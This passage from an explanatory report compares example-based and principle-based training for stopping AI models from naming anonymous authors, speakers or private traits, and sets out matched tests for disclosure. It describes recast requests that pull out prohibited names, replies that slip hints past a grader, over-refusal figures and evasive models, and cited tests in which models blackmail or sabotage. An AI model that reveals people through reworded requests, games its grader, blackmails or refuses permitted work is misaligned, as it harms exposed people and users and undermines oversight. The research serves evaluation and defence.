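All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. They show that training on examples can change this behaviour a lot, but the model did less well on requests it was permitted to answer. The released GPT-4o still failed on 17% of the speaker-identification requests it should have answered. The 84% in the last row combines refusals with hedged answers, so readers can't tell whether the remaining errors were mostly excessive caution or prohibited guesses.

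Hedging also protects privacy less than it might seem to. "They sound British" may change a listener's estimate of someone's nationality almost as much as "they are British". A hedge does make a wrong answer less misleading, so it is worth using where the rule permits the inference. A hedged guess still counts as a disclosure where the rule prohibits the inference, as the repaired clause does for ethnicity.

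Broad refusals disadvantaged people who had a good reason to ask. Blind users who tested GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes wanted descriptions of the faces of friends and relatives. OpenAI said it was designing the product to describe faces without naming anyone, and called its refusal of ungrounded inferences a conservative approach that it hoped to relax. Over-refusal with images was still common a year later. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports a test that combined text with images and included both permitted and prohibited requests. GPT-4o answered only 48% of the permitted requests, while the newer o1 answered 96%. The share of safe replies was slightly lower for o1, at 96% compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

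Refusal rates were also much lower under other conditions. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that under different framings, GPT-4o refused to identify 12 public figures by voice in only 1.5% to 16.1% of cases, depending on the speaker. These figures don't measure a disclosure gap, because the paper gives no refusal rate for a plain request about the same recordings, and OpenAI's 98% came from a different test.

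### What later system cards report

OpenAI (2025) published more detailed results with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it released in April of that year. It tested ordinary and adversarial requests separately for both identification and ungrounded inference from images. The scores measure how often each model handled requests correctly.

| Test | Requests | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
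| Identifying a person | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identifying a person | Adversarial | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference | Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Ungrounded inference | Adversarial | 82% | 81% | 92% |

A developer who tested o1 only with ordinary requests would have concluded that it never identified anyone. The 23-point drop is close to a disclosure gap, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the two sets used the same photos, so the adversarial set may have been harder. The newer o3 did much better on adversarial requests, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

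After that, the rule becomes hard to track from one model to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced new image tests covering subjects such as hate, extremism and self-harm, but not identification or inference. The card does include a test of privacy-invasive tasks, on which the agent scored 98.5%, and a policy against going online to "fetch or infer" highly private personal data. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also leave out identification. For voice, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists speaker identification among the subjects that red-teamers tried, but gives no separate result. OpenAI may still run the older tests privately, but these cards don't show whether the refusals have improved since o3.

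None of these identification tests checks whether a model will name the author of a text. Naming the nurse from her prose is much like naming her from her voice, yet the models that Desai and colleagues tested almost never refused to name an author. Refusals can carry over from one medium to another. When OpenAI converted its written safety tests to speech, GPT-4o gave safe replies to 95% of the written requests and 93% of the spoken ones. But those tests applied the same policies in both media. OpenAI may never have included authorship in its training on identification, in which case the models hadn't learned a refusal that could carry over from voices to prose.

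### Matched pairs

For a model to learn the intended rule, its training data has to vary the wording of requests independently of the conclusions they would produce. Matched pairs do this in two ways.

| What stays the same | One request | Its partner | Target replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The plain question of who wrote the nurse's post | A stylistic analysis of the post that ends with the closest author | Describe the style and withhold the name both times |
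| The conclusion | The applicant's ethnicity | The family's likely origins, judged by dialect | Assess the letter and withhold the guess both times |
| The wording | "Who wrote this?" about the nurse's post | "Who wrote this?" about a disputed *Federalist* essay | Withhold the nurse's name, but name Madison |
| The wording | "Is this person ill?" about a colleague's post | "Is this person ill?" about a character in a novel | Withhold the guess about the colleague, but discuss the character |

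Pairs of requests that seek the same conclusion in different words teach the model that rewording a request doesn't change the right answer. The model also learns not to refuse because of a suspicious phrase alone when it trains on pairs that share wording but seek different conclusions. Adding the employer's question about dialect and the letter about the ethnicity survey to the toy dataset, each with the right target, would make the word-based rule wrong on two of eight examples, so the model could no longer fit the data by relying on the word.

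Under GPT-4o's exception for quotations, the same question can require different answers. If an unknown person recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address and the user asks who is speaking, the model should say Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse the same question when a celebrity says something ordinary. For GPT-4V, OpenAI instead changed the form of requests for illicit advice and kept the answer the same. It replaced the most harmful phrases in written requests with pictures of the same things, and human reviewers removed versions whose meaning had changed. A developer who uses a model to reword privacy requests needs a similar review, because a reworded request may no longer seek the prohibited conclusion.

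The model can also learn shortcuts from the pairs. If the examples withhold the author's name only for modern forum posts and give it only for eighteenth-century texts, the model could learn to withhold names for modern prose. It would then refuse to repeat the byline on a newspaper column, and it might name a living novelist who imitates Georgian English. The developer therefore has to vary the period and genre of the texts both in the examples that withhold a name and in those that give one.

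Xue and colleagues provide evidence that matched data can help even in small amounts. They compared about 22,000 general-purpose requests from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless requests they built from the harmful training examples. The table shows refusal rates for a Llama 3 model.

| Test requests | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
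| Harmless school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests | 14% | 99% | 92% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals on school maths, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked harmful. It also complied with about 8% of the harmful requests, up from about 1% with the general data. A second model, based on Qwen 2.5, showed the same pattern. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies, so they could have missed unusually worded refusals or counted a reply that apologised and then answered as a refusal.

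The experiment used pairs that kept the harmless wording and removed the harm. It had no pairs that kept a prohibited conclusion and changed its wording, so it provides evidence about over-refusal but not about recast requests. For the nurse's post, a developer would need both types of pairs and should check whether each improvement in helpfulness also increases the disclosure rate.

Reward training can reinforce the same lesson by scoring the content of the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completions, which reward the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. It reports better safety than with o3, which it had trained to refuse, especially on requests that could have good or bad uses. It doesn't report separate results for inferences about people,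 but the approach suits a rule based on what the reply concludes.

### Holding back a kind of recasting

Even good pairs may teach the model only the kinds of recasting they contain. A random split between training and test data won't reveal this. If the developer writes 1,000 guessing games and trains on 900, the other 100 only test whether the model recognises another guessing game. To find out whether the model has learned the rule, the developer has to leave a whole kind of recasting out of training and test the model on it.

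For example, the developer could train on requests presented as technical methods, linguistic descriptions, hypotheticals and professional purposes, and hold back games and requests split into steps for testing. Suppose the model then states the prohibited conclusion on 2% of direct requests, 3% of recast requests of the kinds it trained on, and 30% of the held-back kinds. It has probably learned to refuse the four kinds it trained on without learning the general rule. The developer can repeat the exercise with other combinations, since one held-back kind may resemble the training data. Repeating the training would be expensive for a large model, but tests on smaller models could reveal the problem early.

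OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach. OpenAI used AI models to generate adversarial requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half of the requests in each fixed test came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that could adapt over several turns, which OpenAI says were quite different from the ones used in training. These results are promising evidence that robustness can extend beyond familiar attacks. However, a request for help with a weapon may be easier to recognise than a stylistic analysis that names a nurse in its last line.

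The developer should keep at least one kind of recasting permanently out of the training data, and should replace it with another if examples ever leak in. Training on every kind that the model is known to fail on would probably improve the model, but it would leave nothing unfamiliar to test it on.

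## Training on written principles, and how it compares with examples

No developer can collect examples of every way to recast a request. Principle-based training tries to make up for this by using the written rule in training. A grader can score the model's replies against the rule, or the model can learn the rule's text and the reasons for it. A model that has learned why it shouldn't name the nurse may withhold her name even when the request takes an unfamiliar form.

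AI companies published four main methods between 2022 and 2025, which differ in where in training they introduce the rule. The differences are easiest to follow with one example request, in which the manager asks for a stylistic analysis of the nurse's post, including which author the style suggests.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic researchers introduced the oldest method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to train a harmless model without asking people to label harmful replies, so they had a model do the judging with a short list of principles, the constitution. For the manager's request, the training would go like this:

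1. Draft. The model describes the long sentences and British spelling, then names the nurse.
2. Critique. The model rereads its draft alongside a principle about privacy and writes down what is wrong with it.
3. Revision. The model rewrites the reply without the name, and the developer fine-tunes it on the new version.
4. AI feedback. The model writes two replies to a request, and a feedback model picks the one that better fits a principle. Many such choices train a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model.
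5. Reinforcement learning. The model answers new requests, and the preference model scores its replies.

Bai and colleagues found that having the model critique its response before revising it led to less harmful revisions than having it revise directly. Crowdworkers rated the results at least as highly as those obtained using human feedback about harmfulness.

The wording of the principles matters in the fourth step. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares Anthropic's standard constitution with one based on public input. The standard one has a principle of choosing the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others", and the public one has a principle of choosing the response that "least invades privacy". With either principle, the feedback model can rate a reply with a guessed name as more invasive than one without it, even if it can't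 tell whether the name is private information. But a bare refusal contains even less information about the nurse than a description of her style, so these principles would push the model towards refusing everything unless the developer also rewarded helpfulness.

The feedback model gives a probability with its choice. If it is 90% sure that the reply without the name is better, the preference model learns to score that reply ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points higher. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% led to better and more robust behaviour at Anthropic. The learned gap is then at most ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This cap probably limits the damage when the feedback model is confident but wrong, which could easily happen with the nurse's post because current models rarely treat naming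 an author as a problem.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the feedback model to decide what harmful means. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced such principles with simple statements about a reply that are either true or false. At OpenAI, where they worked, these included whether the reply apologises and whether it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training program adds the results to an ordinary helpfulness score:

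*R*(total) = *R*(helpful) + Σ *w*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ

Here *φ*ᵢ is the probability that statement *i* is true and *w*ᵢ is the statement's weight. The developer ranks sample replies by the written policy, then fits the weights so that a higher-ranked reply scores at least one point more than a lower-ranked one.

Two statements would cover most of the manager's request: "the reply reveals the author", weighted −7, and "the reply describes the style", weighted 1. The scores in the table are invented.

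| Reply | Helpfulness score | Reveals author | Describes style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description ending with the nurse's name | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | −2.81 |
| Bare refusal | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −1.05 |
| Description alone | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.84 |
| Description with a hint that the grader misses | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 3.43 |

The rule ranks the first three replies correctly. But the hint makes the reply more useful to the manager, and the grader doesn't penalise it, so reinforcement learning would teach the model to hint. The grader's quality is therefore critical. In tests by Mu and colleagues, the largest grader judged 94% of statements correctly and the smallest 44%. A hint about a nurse's identity is also harder to spot than an apology, since it may mean something only to people on her ward.

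Mu and colleagues compared their method with training on examples that human annotators labelled. Reviewers judged replies to 353 requests, 283 that were permitted and 70 that called for a refusal.

| Training | Replies with no disallowed content | Permitted requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human-labelled safety examples | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

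The rules produced much less over-refusal, but the safety figures are less reassuring than they look. They seem to cover replies to all 353 requests, so a safety score of 97.3% means about ten replies were unsafe. If all ten came from the 70 requests that called for a refusal, the model failed on one in seven of those. A developer might accept that failure rate for mildly rude jokes but not for naming whistleblowers.

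In an early run, the model trained on examples refused every permitted request because the annotators had supplied too few low-rated refusals to show that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues fixed the data before the final comparison, but the model still refused too often. With rules, the developer can generate whatever bad replies are missing.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards use written rules to judge a model's replies, but the model doesn't have to learn the text of those rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that directly teaches a model the text of its rules, for models that reason before they answer.

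OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each sample request, it puts the relevant part of the specification in the model's instructions, and the model reasons about that text and writes a reply. A reward model that has the specification filters out poor replies. OpenAI then removes the specification from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and replies, so the model has to recall the rule without seeing it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

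A model reasoning well about the manager's request would work out that the analysis ends in an identification and that the rule applies however the request is worded, so the reply should describe the style and withhold the name. In OpenAI's published example, a user instead disguised a request for help with avoiding the police by encoding it, and o1, one of the first models trained this way, decoded it, recognised the trick and refused.

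OpenAI says o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. But o1's drop on adversarial requests to identify people in photos suggests that learning to reason about a specification didn't make it reliable against such requests. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that training was about identifying people.

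Written reasoning can help a developer find out why the model named the nurse. For example, the model may have classed her post as a historical text. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

### Safe completions

Refusal training often depends on guessing the user's intent, and the manager's intent is hidden. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which evaluates the reply instead. The model first learns to reason about the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards useful replies and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. A reply can also be rewarded for indirect help, such as suggesting a safer alternative.

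Under this method, the manager and a literature student who sent the same request could get the same analysis, with no one named. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining failures were less severe. But proportional penalties could be too small when several mild disclosures together identify the nurse, so the score should reflect the whole conversation.

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a later attempt at a compromise between refusing and helping, keeps a firm boundary around what the model refuses but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This suits the nurse's case well, since the model can always withhold her name and still help the hospital check her claims.

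### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues tested how specific the principles in a constitution need to be. They wanted to discourage five kinds of statement by a model, such as saying it wanted power or wanted to avoid being shut down. They trained one preference model using four principles for each kind of statement, and another using nine versions of a general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Both used the same questions and pairs of replies, so only the principles differed.

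They then tested both models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and at least one risky one. The general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. It did worst on statements in which a model insisted on its own identity. There, the model trained on it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The general principle also seemed to work only in the largest models they tried, with 175 billion parameters.

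The result was more impressive on ordinary harmful content. In 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed, a preference model trained on the general principle and a broader set of questions, without examples of that kind of harm, did better than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm.

Kundu and colleagues also used the general principle in reinforcement learning. When the preference model had no data on helpfulness, the trained model became evasive after about 250 steps. Adding 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness prevented this, and the model ended up nearly as harmless as one trained with a conventional constitution. Crowdworkers told to penalise evasion rated the evasive model lower, but it scored as the most harmless of the three models compared on an automatic measure of harm. A developer who measures only disclosure could likewise reward a model that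 refuses to discuss the nurse's prose at all.

A general principle about benefiting humanity would be a poor guide to whether the model should name her, because a feedback model could use it to support either protecting whistleblowers or finding the author to help the hospital investigate its errors. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal reading of this research, points out that a model interprets a vague principle using its training data, and that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before release. Here, that data probably includes a lot of writing that admires scholars for unmasking pseudonymous authors.

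Anthropic has since moved away from short lists of principles. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) says the company's earlier constitution focused more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in particular situations. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. That much explanation should leave a model less to fill in from its training data.

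### Teaching the reasons

The best evidence that reasons help comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The Anthropic researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, then tested it in fictional scenarios where a model working on its own could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They measured how often it took such actions. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

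| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same reasoned replies | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

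The most useful comparison is between the 15% and 3% results. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, which were about the same size, but the replies with more ethical reasoning worked much better. Kutasov and colleagues got those replies by telling the model that wrote them to value things like honesty and human decision-making, then removed these instructions before training. The instructions may have improved the replies in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

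The advice data is the more striking case because it contains no scenario like the test. The user has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, yet the training improved what the model did when it had to act for itself. To create the data, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution at hand. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so training on conversations about ethics achieved very little unless the replies applied the constitution well.

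Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through generated documents. Some resembled ordinary reading material and discussed how Claude should behave, and others were stories about AI systems acting admirably. In one set of experiments, a large collection of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios. Documents taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer conversations did. In a smaller type of Claude model, the benefit also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

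However, a model may know the constitution without fully adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. Similarly, a model trained on a privacy rule might correctly explain why Claude shouldn't unmask whistleblowers, then name the nurse who blew the whistle.

Training directly on a test can hide this kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from the test, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did, the first production model to use the newer methods.

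The benefits may be smaller for prohibited inferences. A model has already learned from many texts that blackmail is wrong, so a little training may be enough to make it apply that knowledge. But naming the author of an anonymous text often looks like a harmless display of skill, and current models do it readily. Training would have to teach the model that this can be harmful before the model could apply the lesson to requests worded in new ways.

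OpenAI is working in a similar direction. In October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and said it was testing new ways to teach them its values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). This is a plan, so it is not yet evidence of how well such training works.

### How the two approaches compare

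| | Examples | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | Can work well on familiar kinds of request, but may fail on others | Generalised better in Anthropic's tests of blackmail and sabotage |
| Over-refusal | 15% of permitted requests in the comparison by Mu and colleagues | 3% in the same comparison, but a general principle made one model evasive |
| Predictability | Fairly good close to the examples | Depends on how the model or grader interprets the text |
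| Cost | Needs new labels when the policy changes | Needs few human labels, but a capable grader |
| Audit | People can inspect every label, but not the rule the model learned from them | People can read the rule, but must check whether the model follows it |

Training on written rules can require far less human labelling than training on examples. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, annotators rated four replies to each request, which would come to nearly 27,000 ratings if they covered all of the roughly 6,700 training conversations. The rule-based method needed 518 human-labelled replies, and refitting its weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. However, someone still has to write the statements and test the grader, and a cheap grader may be too inaccurate to use.

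Written principles make it easier to trace a mistake to its cause. If the model starts withholding Madison's name, the developer can check whether the clause failed to exempt dead authors or the grader ignored the exemption. If the model was trained on thousands of labels instead, the cause could be an annotator's habit that nobody wrote down. For instance, some annotators who worked with Mu and colleagues preferred replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

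The main weakness of training on principles is that the resulting behavior is hard to predict. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model trained on a general principle may look robustly harmless and still fail in unexpected ways. A long explanation can narrow the possible interpretations, but it also gives the model more passages to weigh against one another.

### Why examples are still necessary

A user can argue with a reason. If the model withholds the nurse's name because she could lose her job if exposed, the manager can reply that the hospital has promised not to punish her, or that patients will die unless someone finds her. The model can't verify either claim. A model that has only learned never to name the author of such a post will be harder to persuade, though it may be wrong in a real emergency.

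Models can also apply a good reason to the wrong case. The nurse's spelling could help a colleague recognise her, so a model trying to prevent exposure might refuse to say that she uses British spelling. An example that includes this analysis shows more clearly that it is allowed than another paragraph about balancing privacy and usefulness would. Conversely, if the reason mentions only lost jobs, a model may treat identifying a retired nurse as safe.

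Examples help most when they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec because several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do when considerations conflict. For a privacy clause, a hospital safety officer who gives a plausible reason for tracing the nurse is a much more informative example than an easy case, such as a stalker who asks for a stranger's address.

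The two approaches overlap in practice. Constitutional AI turns principles into revised replies and comparisons, and deliberative alignment turns a specification into examples of reasoning. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on ideal replies before applying the rule-based rewards, and the model over-refused more when they skipped that step. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it works best to combine teaching principles with demonstrating good behaviour. They also found that existing examples became more useful when the surrounding instructions varied more and mentioned tools the model didn't need. Developers should therefore probably train on both principles and examples, with a written reason in each example and widely varied requests.

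### An experiment on prohibited inferences

None of these studies compared examples with principles on prohibited inferences. Mu and colleagues covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, while Kutasov and colleagues covered actions such as blackmail. Even a fairly small research group could run a direct comparison.

The researchers would first need authors the model can recognise. Open models are the easiest to retrain, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified only 5% of the conference reviewers in the study by Desai and colleagues. At that rate, finding 300 recognisable texts would take about 6,000 candidates and could expose real people. The researchers could more safely invent several hundred writers, give each a blog with a distinctive style, and train the model on the blogs. They could then confirm that the model recognises new posts by the same writers. A smaller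 test with consenting real authors would show whether the results carry over to natural prose.

They would train six versions of the model from this starting point. They would also train each version on the same ordinary conversations so that it remained a useful assistant.

| Version | Additional training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None about privacy | Shows how often the model names authors anyway |
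| Examples | 2,000 requests with the correct reply and no reason | Tests ordinary example-based training |
| Padded examples | The same replies with extra remarks about the text | Shows whether longer replies help by themselves |
| Reasoned examples | The same replies with the reason for the decision | Tests the effect of reasons |
| Documents | Articles and stories that explain the rule, with no sample requests | Tests whether the model can apply a rule it has only read about |
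| Combined | The documents and the reasoned examples | Tests the mixture that developers are likely to use |

The padded version matters because Kutasov and colleagues' reasoned replies may have differed from the others in ways besides the reasons they gave. The padded replies should match the reasoned ones in length and decision. The researchers should also train each version several times, since chance can affect the outcome. Mu and colleagues averaged results from five points late in training because the scores varied so much.

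The training data would cover direct requests and most kinds of recasting, and guessing games and requests split into steps would appear only in the test. The researchers could also train the model only on requests to infer authorship and test it on requests to infer protected attributes, to see whether it had learned a broader lesson about exposing people. In another part of the test, the user would dispute the reason for the rule, to show whether giving a model reasons makes it easier to argue out of its decision.

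The researchers would mainly measure the disclosure rate on each kind of request, counting wrong guesses as disclosures. They would report the disclosure gap alongside the two rates used to calculate it, and would measure over-refusal with matched permitted requests, such as describing a post's style or attributing an eighteenth-century essay. To detect hints, they could give each reply to a person with a list of 20 possible authors. If the reply reveals nothing, that person should pick the right author about 5% of the time. A much higher rate would mean the model was disclosing the answer without stating it.

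About 300 test posts per version would be enough to detect a fairly large difference. If one version disclosed the author on 30% of the unfamiliar requests and another on 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 3 to 17 percentage points. Detecting a difference of two or three points would take thousands of posts.

The reasons would be worth keeping in the training data if the examples with reasons beat the padded ones on the unfamiliar requests without causing more over-refusal. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from longer or more careful replies, and the developer could stop writing reasons and collect more varied requests instead. If the model trained with reasons did better on guessing games but revealed the name when the user argued, the developer could keep the reasons and add examples in which the model withholds the name despite a persuasive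 argument.

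## Testing a model with the same data and a reworded request

After training a model on the repaired clause, a developer still has to check whether the model follows it when the manager rewords the request. The clearest test changes only the request and keeps the text and the forbidden conclusion the same. If the model withholds the nurse's name after a plain question but gives it at the end of a stylistic analysis, the wording probably caused the difference, though the tester still has to rule out chance and a few other explanations.

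### Building a matched test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose texts or records with a known answer that the model is able to reach, preferably about invented or consenting people.
2. Write down the forbidden conclusion, along with any hints that would amount to giving it. For the nurse's post, these would include the title of her blog.
3. Write one request that names the conclusion openly and several that recast it. A full answer to each must deliver the same conclusion, and none should come from the matched pairs in the training data.
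4. Add permitted requests about the same data, such as a summary of the nurse's claims or a description of her style.
5. Run each request several times, each time in a new conversation, and score everything the model produces.

Two requests can look like a matched pair even though they are for different things. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed image models pairs of AI-generated faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay. Google's model refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's 91%. But when asked to edit a face so that the person looked gay or straight, Google's model almost never refused, and OpenAI's refused only 17% to 30% of the time, depending on the set of faces. The edits relied on stereotypes, since a simple classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with at least 83% accuracy. This is a different harm from disclosure,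 because an edited picture doesn't reveal the original person's orientation. A tester who counted the edits as disclosures would overstate the disclosure gap.

A reworded request can also change too many things at once. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether models would write fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims under several framings. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request under some framings and almost none when the user asked for coaching. But the framings changed the model's role, the output format, the stated intent and whether the request named its target, so the result can't show which change mattered. To find out whether a stated purpose makes a model more willing to name the nurse, a tester should add only the purpose to the plain question.

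The best example of a matched design comes from a different subject, research misconduct. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, wrote 270 scenarios, such as a researcher who wants to hide contradictory evidence. Each scenario has four requests for help with the misconduct, ranging from most overt to most covert, and one legitimate request. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell with each step:

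| Wording | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% |
| Overt | 55.5% |
| Covert | 45.4% |
| Most covert | 28.3% |

This effect is large, but it depends partly on where misconduct begins. A covert request to play down an inconvenient result may be close to a request for ordinary writing advice, and a model that gives ordinary advice hasn't failed. Requests for prohibited inferences are easier to compare across wordings, because the tester can check whether the answer contains the name.

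### Scoring the whole answer

Judging an answer only by its opening can be badly misleading, because an answer that starts with a refusal and then names the nurse is still a disclosure. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish strict refusals, which contain no inference, from soft refusals, which open with a refusal and may then make the inference anyway.

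An answer can also leave out the name and still identify the person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each with details of a real person who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit. They asked models to name the interviewees, in most cases with web search. On a sample of 143 interviews, the models named the right person 75.1% of the time on average. After Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, the average fell to 21.6%.

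The instruction protected people less than the scores for correct names suggest. The models withheld a name in 989 cases, but in 58% of those they still described the person in detail, including occupation, employer and research area. In 37%, the person's name had already appeared in the search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one version of GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 0% for correct names under the instruction, but Gemini retrieved the person's name for 62% of the interviews and nearly always described the identifying evidence, while GPT-5.6 Terra retrieved it for 18% and usually returned an empty answer.

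If the model can search the web, the tester should record the searches as well as the reply. A search result that contains the nurse's name doesn't disclose it to the manager, but the manager may be able to open the search log. The model might also use the name in a later step.

Wen and Li sort answers into four groups: the right name, a wrong name, a description that names nobody, and no attempt. Keeping wrong names separate is useful because they harm someone else. When a model's search results included the right person but the model still got the answer wrong, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

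A program can find names if it allows for nicknames, initials and small spelling mistakes. Detecting hints requires a human reader or a second model as judge, and the judge should know the answer. The tester also has to check the judge's scores. Meguimtsop and colleagues had three people score 1,000 of their models' answers and compared the results with those of their main judge, GPT-5.5. Cohen's kappa was 0.857, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

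The tester should run each request more than once. When Datta and colleagues sent OpenAI's image model an identical request five times, it sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Suppose a model names the nurse on 20% of runs. If the runs are independent, a manager who tries five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting the name at least once. The tester should report both figures, because the second shows the risk when a user keeps trying.

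### Four measures and a worked example

A tester should report the refusal rate along with the disclosure rate and the disclosure gap. The refusal rate is the share of requests on which the model declines to help at all and discloses nothing. On permitted requests, this is the over-refusal rate.

Suppose a tester tries three requests on each of 200 posts by writers the model can recognise. The results are invented.

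| Request | Names someone | Helps without a name | Refuses outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about who wrote the post | 10 | 70 | 120 |
| Stylistic analysis that ends with the closest author | 68 | 120 | 12 |
| Description of the style (permitted) | 4 | 180 | 16 |

The disclosure rate is 5% on the direct request and 34% on the recast one, a disclosure gap of 29 percentage points. The over-refusal rate is 8%. The refusal rate falls from 60% to 6%, nearly twice the disclosure gap, because the model often answered the stylistic request and left out the name, as the repaired clause requires. A tester who looked only at refusals would have counted those 120 good answers as failures.

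The model gave the four names in the last row even though the user asked only for a description. These names need separate attention because they don't affect the disclosure gap or the over-refusal rate.

Because each post appears under both wordings, the tester can calculate the uncertainty in the gap from the posts on which the results differ. Suppose the model named someone only after the recast request for 62 posts and only after the direct request for 4. The gap is (62 − 4)/200, or 29 points. Its standard error is

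√(62 + 4 − (62 − 4)²/200) / 200 = 3.5 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 36 points.

The permitted requests stop a model from doing well by refusing everything. XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. *PsychoSafe* (2026) shows why a tester needs both sets. After training, a Qwen model refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts, down from 59%. Testing on the safe prompts alone would have missed this, and the model's 3.6% refusal rate on them would have looked excellent.

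### InferLink: two tables and one shared customer

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces InferLink, the most relevant matched test so far. InferLink measures how often models link anonymous records to identified ones. It uses tables instead of prose, so the models need no prior knowledge of anyone.

Each case has two tables of 10 records. In a published example, one table holds customers' purchase histories under their customer numbers, and the other holds anonymous activity logs from product reviews. Exactly one customer appears in both. The tables have no identifier in common, but they share five columns. Three are broad, such as product category, and two are more distinctive, such as an unusual frequency of refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own. A model can find the shared customer by matching records on the shared columns.

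Ko and colleagues discarded any scenario in which an analyst could do the work with one table or match the records through a direct identifier. They then made 20 pairs of tables for each of three kinds of clue: personal habits, places and times, and a mixture of both. Each pair came with three requests:

- Benign analysis: the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who review more products also spend more.
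- Open re-identification: the user asks which customers appear in both tables, but names nobody.
- Named target: the user gives a customer number and asks the model to find that person in the anonymous table.

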